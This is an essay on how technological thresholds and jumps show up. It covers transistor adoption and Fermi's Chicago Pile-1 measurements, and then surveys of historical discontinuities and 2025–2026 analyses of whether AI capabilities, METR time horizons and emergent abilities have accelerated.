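Valve sales peaked in 1955, more than seven years after the demonstration. In 1962 manufacturers still sold 94% as many as in 1950, largely because people needed spare parts for old radios and televisions. Sales of valves for new equipment had fallen by 37% over the same period, while replacement sales had nearly doubled. Anyone who watched only the total would have underestimated how far engineers had moved to transistors.

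The changeover came earlier when measured by sales value than by units sold. In 1959, semiconductor devices of all kinds brought in about $400 million, more than the $369 million from the type of valve in the table, but about five of those valves were still sold for every transistor.

The date when transistors replaced valves also depends on the product. Frank Dukat, who managed transistor production at the electronics company Raytheon, explained that hearing aids switched in 1953, even though each transistor cost more than eight dollars, because a hearing aid has to be small and use little power. A pocket radio went on sale in October 1954. New computer designs used only transistors by 1960, according to the Computer History Museum's *1953*. But a television did not need to be small, and in 1956 no transistor on the market was both fast enough and able to supply the voltage for a large picture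 tube. Electronics (1965) reported that makers of colour televisions were still undecided about transistors, when a suitable one cost five to ten dollars and a valve cost one dollar.

Each product therefore had its own threshold, the price at which the transistor's advantages were worth the extra cost. As transistors became cheaper and better, they passed these thresholds one after another, so the industry as a whole changed gradually. Dukat understood this in 1956, but he was less successful in predicting which material the industry would adopt. He thought silicon transistors would always cost more than germanium ones unless somebody found a cheap way to purify silicon. Silicon is now the standard material for computer chips.

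### The reactor and the factor k

A nuclear reactor has a natural threshold that physicists can calculate, and Turing used it in his comparison between minds and atomic piles. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The Nuclear Museum defines the *multiplication factor* k as the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. Suppose 1,000 atoms split. If k is 0.9, they cause 900 more fissions, then 810, and after fifty generations only about five. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth generation has about 117,000. If k is 1, the critical value, every generation has 1,000.

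Some neutrons never reach another uranium atom because impurities absorb them or they escape through the surface. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, since its volume grows faster than its surface area. Its builders can therefore raise k by adding material. Inserting cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowers it.

In 1941 nobody knew whether any arrangement of uranium could bring k above 1. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist working in the United States, led experiments to find out. His colleagues embedded lumps of uranium in graphite, which slows neutrons, and built thirty piles that were too small to sustain a reaction. From these they could estimate what k would be in an infinitely large pile with the same pattern of uranium and graphite. The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* gives values of 1.07 for uranium metal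 and 1.03 to 1.04 for uranium oxide. Because these values were above 1, a large enough pile ought to sustain a reaction.

### How Fermi's team measured their approach

In November 1942 the team began to build Chicago Pile-1, layer by layer, in a squash court under the stands of a university stadium. Every night they left indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. The foil's radioactivity rose as the pile grew. In theory it would become infinite at the critical size, but it is hard to predict from such a steep curve when, or at which layer, the pile will reach that size.

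So they plotted R²/A instead, where R is the pile's effective radius. The R² corrects for the rise in A that would come with size even in a material whose k could only just reach 1. R²/A falls to zero at the critical size, and the plot was close to a straight line, so they could extend it to zero and read off the layer at which the pile would become critical. In a simplified example without the R² correction, five more layers raise the activity from 10 units to 20, so its inverse falls from 0.10 to 0.05. If the line stays straight, another five layers will bring the inverse to zero.

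According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), Fermi could predict the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before the pile was finished. Calculation alone had been much less accurate. The pile reached critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team had hung a cloth bag around it so they could pump out the air, which absorbs neutrons, but they never needed to.

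On 2 December, with the pile complete, Fermi's team held the reaction down with cadmium rods and withdrew the last one in steps. Below the critical value, the neutron count rises after each step and then levels off, while above it the count keeps growing exponentially. Each time George Weil pulled the rod out further, Fermi correctly predicted where the pen on the recorder would level off. Just before lunch, an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile and stopped the reaction because somebody had set its trigger too low.

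In the middle of the afternoon Fermi asked for another foot and told a colleague that this time the line would not level off. He checked the growth rate with a slide rule several times over the next few minutes, found it constant, and announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. They let it run for 28 minutes. (Even this event has a disputed time. The original account has Weil moving the rod at 3:25, but the official time is now 3:36.)

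To know that they had crossed the threshold, the observers had to see whether the neutron count levelled off, however high it was. The count had already climbed so far while k was still below 1 that they had to change the recorder's scale. Close to the threshold, it takes a long time to see whether the curve is levelling off. With a rod one centimetre past the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double, because a small share of the neutrons emerges only after a delay. With every rod out, k was about 1.0006, and the highest power that day was half a watt. As at r = 1 in the models of AI research, the threshold was exact but there was no jump.

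### What the public knew

Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, telephoned the news to a colleague at Harvard in an improvised code: "The Italian navigator has landed in the New World." A guard outside the squash court asked one of the physicists whether something had happened inside.

The government was already negotiating with the chemical company DuPont to build a $350 million plant on the same principles before the result was known. Officials could take this risk because they had measurements of k and a theory for applying them to a larger reactor.

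The public learned about the project in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan and published its official report. That was two years and eight months after the experiment, nearly as long as the gap between the Wrights' 24-mile flight and the demonstration in France. This delay was due to secrecy rather than disbelief, since the people who could see the threshold coming had agreed, or been ordered, to keep quiet.

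### Why the reactor's threshold was visible beforehand

Fermi's team had a theory that gave the critical value of a single control parameter, which combined everything relevant, and an instrument that responded to that parameter before they reached the threshold. In 1934, without such a theory, Fermi had misread an experiment in Rome. He bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought he had made new, heavier elements. He had split the atom, but nobody recognised this until about five years later. He received the 1938 Nobel Prize for the supposed discovery of the new elements.

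The Wrights had worked out a good theory of flight. A powered machine can stay up only if its engine can overcome the drag at the speed where the wings support its weight, and the brothers had calculated from their own laboratory tests that their engine could. Most of the public had no theory or a wrong one. Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American scientists, had argued that heavier-than-air flight would need a new metal or an unknown force.

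The usefulness of each invention was harder to predict than its first success. A useful aeroplane needed range, control, safety and room for a load, and no single number combined them. A transistor could amplify a voice in 1947, but transistors could still be too expensive for a television in 1965. Physicists could use k to predict when a reactor would sustain its reaction, but not what governments would do with it. The ratio r is a possible equivalent of k for AI research, but estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, while Fermi's values of k for his materials were all above 1.

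### False dawns

The Wrights and the transistor are famous partly because people were slow to appreciate them, while announcements that deserved to be ignored are less well known. Crouch's *The Flight Claims of Gustave Whitehead* examines one from August 1901, when the *Bridgeport Sunday Herald* in Connecticut reported that Whitehead, a German immigrant, had flown a powered machine. The report came more than two years before Kitty Hawk and read like an eyewitness account. But Smithsonian magazine reports that Whitehead's company failed and that none of the powered machines he built after 1902 left the ground.

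Whitehead still has supporters, whose one fair complaint is that the Smithsonian Institution, where Crouch worked, holds the Wrights' aeroplane under a contract that obliges it to call that machine the first. Crouch has said that he would support an earlier claim if the evidence convinced him. The failure of Whitehead's later machines is better evidence against Whitehead's claim than Crouch's assurance is, since an inventor who had flown in 1901 should have been able to do it again.

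An editor who remembered Whitehead had good reason to distrust the news from Kitty Hawk. If only one of twenty reports of flying machines is true, an editor who rejects them all is right 95% of the time, though the one mistake may matter more than the nineteen correct rejections. The army board had similar reason for doubt, since its files were full of letters from inventors of perpetual-motion machines, but it was wrong not to check. *Scientific American* settled the matter in a few weeks simply by writing to witnesses.

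We can't tell from these stories how often people overlook a real breakthrough. Historians looked up page 46 of *The New York Times* because the transistor later became important, and nobody has much reason to collect short notices about devices that disappeared. A fair estimate would require listing announcements before anyone knew how they would turn out, then following up every one.

### Choosing the date afterwards

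Hindsight also affects which event people choose as the turning point. The Wrights' first flight, on 17 December 1903, became important because of their later flights. If they had given up when a gust wrecked their machine that day, historians might now describe it as a promising attempt and date powered flight from someone else's work. Hindsight also makes a self-sustaining chain reaction (k = 1) look inevitable in accounts of the Chicago pile, although in 1941 its builders did not know that they could reach it.

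Hindsight can make people look more short-sighted than they were. The Linda Hall Library notes that the *Times*'s treatment of the transistor later came to seem short-sighted, but even a reader who grasped its importance at once would have waited more than six years to buy a transistor pocket radio.

If historians eventually agree on one of the three dates in Toner's list of claims that AGI had arrived, people who doubted that claim at the time will probably seem as obtuse as the editor in Dayton, even if they had good reasons, and few will remember the other two dates.

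## Measured trends: how often technologies jump, and whether AI's pace has changed

Famous inventions are a poor guide to how often technologies jump. The most thorough attempt to count these jumps is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which AI Impacts, a small research group, kept extending until April 2020. It took measures of technology, such as the height of the tallest building, and compared each new record with a continuation of the past trend. If a metric has been gaining 10 points a year and a new product lands 25 points above the trend line, the jump is worth 2.5 years of progress.

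The group ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was regular enough that the new record clearly didn't belong to it.

### Ten large jumps

The group studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, in 20 of the trends. But 68 of the 88 were not robust, because they came from patchy or irregular data, in which a record can easily fall far from any estimate of the trend. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discusses possible causes of each.

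| Event | Measure | Size of jump, in years | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | First colossal stone building in Egypt |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's enthusiasm |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Electricity replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed after a month |
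| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aeroplanes reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 | New theory of bridge design, very busy crossing |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | New physics, huge spending, a critical mass |
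| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | A missile must fly fast to fly far |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | Unexpected class of materials |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that affected the record only once a different quantity crossed a threshold. The Wrights' first machine could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not cross until their range reached about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of improvement in their speed raised the record for crossing speed all at once in 1919. Grace thinks people could have predicted the missile's jump by watching rockets improve faster than aeroplanes and working out what speed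 a rocket would need to cross an ocean.

Other jumps seem to have had little to do with what engineers had recently learned. The Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy and explosive power for range, and Grace suspects that Germany could have built something like it earlier but had no reason to. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for another forty years.

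### How the measure and the curve change the count

Nuclear weapons increased energy per unit of weight by about 7,000 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was faster than a ship only for messages of up to about 1,400 words. In the comments on a forum essay, *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader objected to people choosing a metric and a period that make historical discontinuities disappear. The objection is fair when someone picks the metric to suit a conclusion, but people can also use different metrics because they care about different things. Nuclear weapons were a jump for a general who wanted to destroy a city with one bomb, but not clearly for a treasury official who wanted cheap explosives.

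The result also depends on which curve we fit to past data. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead if we assume that ships had been growing exponentially. But British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for large ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. A hyperbola rises to infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s, so ships could not have kept following it.

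AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are more like an upper limit than an average. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. Each trend had about one chance in a thousand of such a jump per year, but this rate is a poor guide to a fast-moving field because some of the histories include thousands of years in which very little happened. The share of new records that were large robust jumps, about 1.4%, may be a better guide.

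Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany trend breaks. In 15 of the 38 trends the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress to continue. Grace called it a quick observation that needed checking, and part of the pattern may be an artefact. When records are years apart and growth suddenly speeds up, the next record will be far above the old trend line even if there was no jump.

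### What AI Impacts concluded about AI

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. The best chess programs improved smoothly between 1984 and 2018, and their most noticeable jump, around 2007, was worth only four or five years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and persuaded many researchers to use neural networks, was a few years ahead of earlier entries, but there were only two years of those to compare it with.

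In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which it first posted in early 2018 and revised in May 2020, AI Impacts wrote that it knew of no compelling argument that AI was more likely to jump than other technologies. It called the base rate of jumps in other technologies "extremely low". It also said that many thinkers disagreed and that it considered the question open. A month before the update, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she used to think, though still not that common.

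One of the arguments AI Impacts rejected is that a small technical improvement might bring a huge gain in value. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed. The better gun would then also be far more expensive, so value for money would hardly jump. This reasoning holds only if people know about the threshold in advance, because otherwise nobody would have spent the extra money to reach it.

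The group also pointed out that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. It thought such a loop would need special reasons to run unusually fast. The base rate of jumps is therefore little guide to recursive self-improvement, which would show up as a trend break.

The base rate also shouldn't give much comfort because it measures jumps in years of progress, which makes them very hard to achieve in a field that already moves fast. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, a factor of more than 100,000. A jump of that size from a one-hour task would lead to a task of about seventy working years. AI could therefore change the world quite abruptly without a jump large enough for AI Impacts to have counted.

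### Epoch AI compares eight curves

For AI it is therefore more useful to look for a change of slope than for a jump of decades. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for one using four measures:

- its own Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale, so that steady doubling becomes a straight line
- an index built from several mathematics tests
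- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

The two specially built indexes use a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty b and each model an ability θ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-curve as θ − b increases. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

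Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A third was a line whose slope could change once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five got steadily steeper, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

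A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. It fitted each curve to the early AI models, measured its error on the later ones, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen beforehand, was the average error over the next six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-breaking models or only the main releases of the big companies, and the conclusions held in all four. It then removed single models or short stretches of data to check whether a different curve would predict best.

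On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up relative to a single line fitted to the data from 2023 onwards. The pair of lines predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Grace had seen the same combination of jump and trend break in other technologies.

Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where a single line fit the data best. The test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies have not been training them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a break in the trend.

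The evidence for a speed-up is strong, but it does not show which curve AI is on. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. These curves stay close together over six months but give completely different forecasts over five years. The split between the two kinds of model is also a little untidy, because companies began to use more computing power for each answer and more *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) at about the same time. Epoch AI also chose the split after reasoning models had done well, which gave the pair of lines some advantage from hindsight.

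All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that AI progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Why a trend break takes so long to confirm

Epoch AI's test came more than a year after the change it detected. The history of METR's time horizon shows how uncertain the change looked in the meantime. When Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. According to the forum essay *METR Time Horizons*, they mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024, but this rested on six models. METR's January 2026 update had more models and longer tasks,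 and the essay treats it as confirmation of the faster pace. Yet in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that when she made her forecasts that month, it was still unclear whether the recent trend was really faster.

The delay arises because a faster trend takes time to separate from the old one. If the horizon had been doubling every seven months and began doubling every three and a half, the new trend would be only 22% above the old one after two months and twice as high after seven. Individual models vary by about that much anyway. Estimates for a single model can also be imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

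Adding new models makes a change in the trend easier to detect, but only slowly at first. Suppose a record model appears every two months and typically falls half a doubling (a factor of 1.4) above or below the trend. If we fit a line to n new models, the typical error in its slope is 0.25 × √(12/(n³ − n)) doublings a month. We want to detect a change from one doubling every seven months to two, which is an increase of about 0.14 doublings a month.

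| New models | Months from first to last | Typical error in the slope | Change divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.06 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 14 | 0.04 | 3.7 |

Statisticians usually want the last column to be at least 2, which here takes about six models and ten months. Analysts working with real data have a harder job because they must also estimate the old slope and don't know when the break occurred. If they try many dates and keep the one with the most dramatic result, they will find breaks that never happened.

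A single model far above the trend line is even less informative, because it could be a fluke, a jump after which progress continues at the old pace, or the start of a steeper trend. Only later models can show which it was. They will fall back to the old line after a fluke, stay about the same distance above it after a jump, and move further above it if the trend has become steeper.

### The Mythos Preview jump

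This problem arose in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models had been improving at a nearly constant rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on 5 February, and Mythos Preview scored about 161 on 7 April. At the earlier rate, that 8-point gain would have taken about six months instead of two.

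On AI Impacts' scale, this is a jump of four months. It attracted attention because of what it might mean for the rate of progress, but the estimated speedup depended almost entirely on where the break was placed. Placing it at Opus 4.5 gave an increase from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, while placing it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave a factor of 4.28.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also converts the score into a time horizon of about 87 hours and calculates that, if the higher speed lasted and the horizon doubled every month, it would exceed five working years by the end of 2026. The article treats this as unlikely, and it didn't happen. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling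 time of about 3.6 months.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several explanations for the single data point. It might be a fluke. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, an increase it could not sustain (Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, so it was probably a much bigger model). AI might have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length, or it might have begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the first two most plausible. Anthropic interviewed human researchers and credited the result to them, but kept the details secret.

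Todd also reported that the jump more or less disappeared when outsiders converted the score to Epoch AI's public index, which covers every company. Anthropic had been behind on that index and may simply have caught up. A model can therefore be a jump for one company but an ordinary step for the industry.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend, but this was only weak evidence that the jump was a fluke, because the model arrived just nine days later and probably belonged to a smaller class. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. By November, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) had refitted the scores published in that report. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted the scores well, but a jump alone did not. On this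 reading, the people who saw a one-off jump in April and those who saw a new trend were both partly right.

Growth in the time horizon also sped up, but probably before Mythos Preview. *METR Time Horizons* had put the doubling time at about three and a half months at the start of 2026 and guessed that it would lengthen again in 2026 or 2027. By November it had not lengthened, nor had it become much shorter. The time horizon rose from 50 minutes to 27 hours in the 20 months between METR's two reports, which is five doublings, or one every four months, although the tasks had changed in the meantime.

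### Karpathy's threshold of December 2025

Some programmers noticed a change well before the statistics could show one. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, wrote that AI agents had "crossed some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025" and that this had "caused a phase shift in software engineering" (*LLM Coding Notes*). In a post that Willison (2026) quoted in February, Karpathy said the change had not been gradual and that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some caveats. He had been dismissive of AI agents only three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*.

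Karpathy called the cause a threshold and the effect a phase shift, but he gave no critical value for "coherence" and no way to measure it. Epoch AI's best-fitting curves have a break in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and they fit the data without a second break in December 2025.

He could still be right about his own work. A programmer who gives a job to an agent has to check the result and fix the mistakes. As long as this takes longer than doing the job by hand, the agent is useless, even if it is improving quickly. Once it takes less time, the programmer can change habits within a week. Transistors passed a similar threshold in one product after another, including hearing aids and televisions. Programmers' jobs are more alike than those products, so many of the jobs could reach the threshold in the same few months. Smooth progress in the models would then cause an abrupt change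 in how people write software. This is a guess, and testing it would require records of how much work programmers gave to agents each month.

### Different measures of the same models

Even on a single test, the estimated doubling time depends on the period measured. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days. Starting from 2023, it was 165 days on the older set of tasks. *METR Time Horizons* gives about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for 2025 alone. Each figure is a reasonable summary of its period, but is incomplete without the starting date.

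The horizon also depends on the required success rate, which is usually 50%, though an employer may want 80%. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. The model was slightly above the trend at 50% and on or slightly below it at 80%, so people who looked at different charts of the same tests disagreed about whether AI progress was speeding up.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. A model improving at a constant pace would seem to improve quickly through the easy stretch and then slow down. This could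 explain part of an earlier speed-up, but not the fast doublings since early 2025, because the best models were already past 30 minutes by then.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would be biased if METR had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

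All of these horizons come from tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from test scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap that large is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can take over any 27-hour job. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because a short horizon can still double quickly. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated ones between June and October. This bears more directly on acceleration, but four months is too short to establish a trend in either direction.

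METR's November update included some work that a computer cannot mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider a single one useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a low level of ability rather than a slow rate of improvement, and METR would have to repeat them over several generations of models to find the rate. (The way a test is scored can also create a jump where ability rises smoothly, a problem that comes up again with neural networks.)

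### Discoveries outside the laboratory

Another way to avoid the weaknesses of tests is to count what people and AI systems discover. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from August 2026, collected public records in three fields and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and the note warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest change was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a program. The last column of the table shows the 2026 count, scaled up to a full year, divided by the 2025 count.

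| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

For OpenSSL and cURL, most of the additional reports credit AI or a company that uses it to find flaws. At Microsoft only 1.3% do, so AI's share of that increase is uncertain. Not all of the new finds were trivial, and in cURL the share with the lowest severity rating fell from 7 in 9 to 22 in 36. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose by 45% on the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. Attackers may take months to exploit a flaw, so that gap could still close.

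Mathematics had probably sped up as well, but it is hard to say by how much. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but nobody knows how many of the extra papers matter. The note therefore also counted solutions to open problems on well-known lists. AI had helped to solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, from the mathematician Stephen Smale's list of 18 problems for the twenty-first century. These results are extraordinary, but mathematicians had solved such problems so rarely before that there is hardly any earlier rate for comparison.

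The note found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the work of making programs faster or more efficient. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 from better software alone, and was still improving at that rate in 2026. AI systems had set some records, including one that cut the time needed to train a small image-recognition model by 23%, but people had made equally large improvements before. The note described this as puzzling because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost.

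One possible explanation is that companies spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities in 2026. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for this work. If people had spent as much on chess programs, Stockfish's progress might have sped up too. Another possible explanation is that companies keep some kinds of discoveries secret. People who find a flaw in someone else's software usually report it so the owner can fix it, but an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has a strong reason not to disclose it. Public records would then miss many of the discoveries that matter most for recursive self-improvement.

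## Sudden changes inside neural networks

Trends across released models show little about how a single network changes during training. Some researchers who study those changes use "phase transition" in the physicist's sense. They can test their claims by training the same network hundreds of times, changing one condition and measuring the result, an experiment nobody can run on the Industrial Revolution.

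### What Huberman and Hogg predicted

In 1987 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted that large AI systems would change their behaviour abruptly when certain parameters passed critical values. One of their examples was a program that searches a branching tree of possibilities. *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) explains the calculation. If every fork has b branches, and a rule of thumb lets each wrong branch through with probability p, the program has about z = bp branches to explore at each fork. The search time grows in proportion to the depth of the tree when z is below 1, but exponentially when z is above 1. With ten branches at every fork, z is 0.9 if the rule rejects 91% of the wrong branches and 1.1 if it rejects 89%, so a slightly worse rule can make a search impractical. Here z plays the same role as Turing's k,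 which also has a critical value of 1.

Their other example was the *spreading activation network*, a model of memory in which activity flows from one concept to the concepts linked to it. In *Observation of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (1987), Shrager, Hogg and Huberman tested the prediction on networks of 100 nodes, stimulating one node and raising the number of links from 20 to 100. In theory, activity should begin to reach distant nodes at an average of one link per node, which means 50 links, since each link has two ends. The share of active nodes rose gradually, as expected in such a small network, but the variation between trials, relative to the average, peaked at about 50 links. They also varied how fast activity spreads relative to how fast it fades. The network always settled down when this ratio was below 1, but activity kept growing when it was above 1.

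They had a control parameter, an order parameter and a critical value they had calculated beforehand. They also expected abrupt changes in AI systems that learn, because learning can add links. But their control parameter was the number of links per node, not the size of the system. A larger network only makes the change sharper. They did not predict that a network would gain a new skill by growing.

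Later writers sometimes credit Huberman and Hogg with other results. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) write that Huberman and Hogg showed how problems become hardest near the boundary between solvable and unsolvable ones. That description fits later work better, such as a 1991 paper by Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor that connected hard search problems with sharp thresholds in random networks.

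### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applied the term "phase transition" to language models, citing Huberman and Hogg. The paper calls an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. When plotted against scale, the score stays close to random guessing up to some point and then climbs.

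"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of abilities that appear in large models but not in smaller ones. On a test of simple arithmetic, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The score of Google's LaMDA rose similarly at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's researchers had suggested that the model's design might be the reason, but Google's PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, beat chance.

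These are steep curves without a fixed critical value. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the scale at which an ability appears is not a permanent property of the ability. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models had failed, possibly because it had better training data. In one study, training a model to follow instructions worked only at 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon did it with 11 billion. The freezing point of water, by contrast, doesn't change when someone finds a better way to cool it. The only order parameter was the test score, which was also what needed explaining. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also points out that abrupt changes in physics depend on conditions such as temperature, not on scale.

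### Ten correct steps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If a model gets each step of an answer right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all L steps right with probability p^L. For an answer that needs ten correct steps:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
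|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five mistakes but hardly raises the score on a test that accepts only perfect answers. With 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear unable to do the task at all. Most of the improvement in the score comes later, when the model is fixing its last one or two mistakes.

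The formula also shows why this kind of jump is not a phase transition. A phase transition gets sharper as the system gets larger, but this jump gets no sharper as the task gets longer. To go from 10% to 90% success on a ten-step task, a model must cut its errors per step from about 21% to 1%, roughly a twentyfold reduction. A hundred-step task needs a better model, but the reduction is again roughly twentyfold, from about 2.3% to 0.1%.

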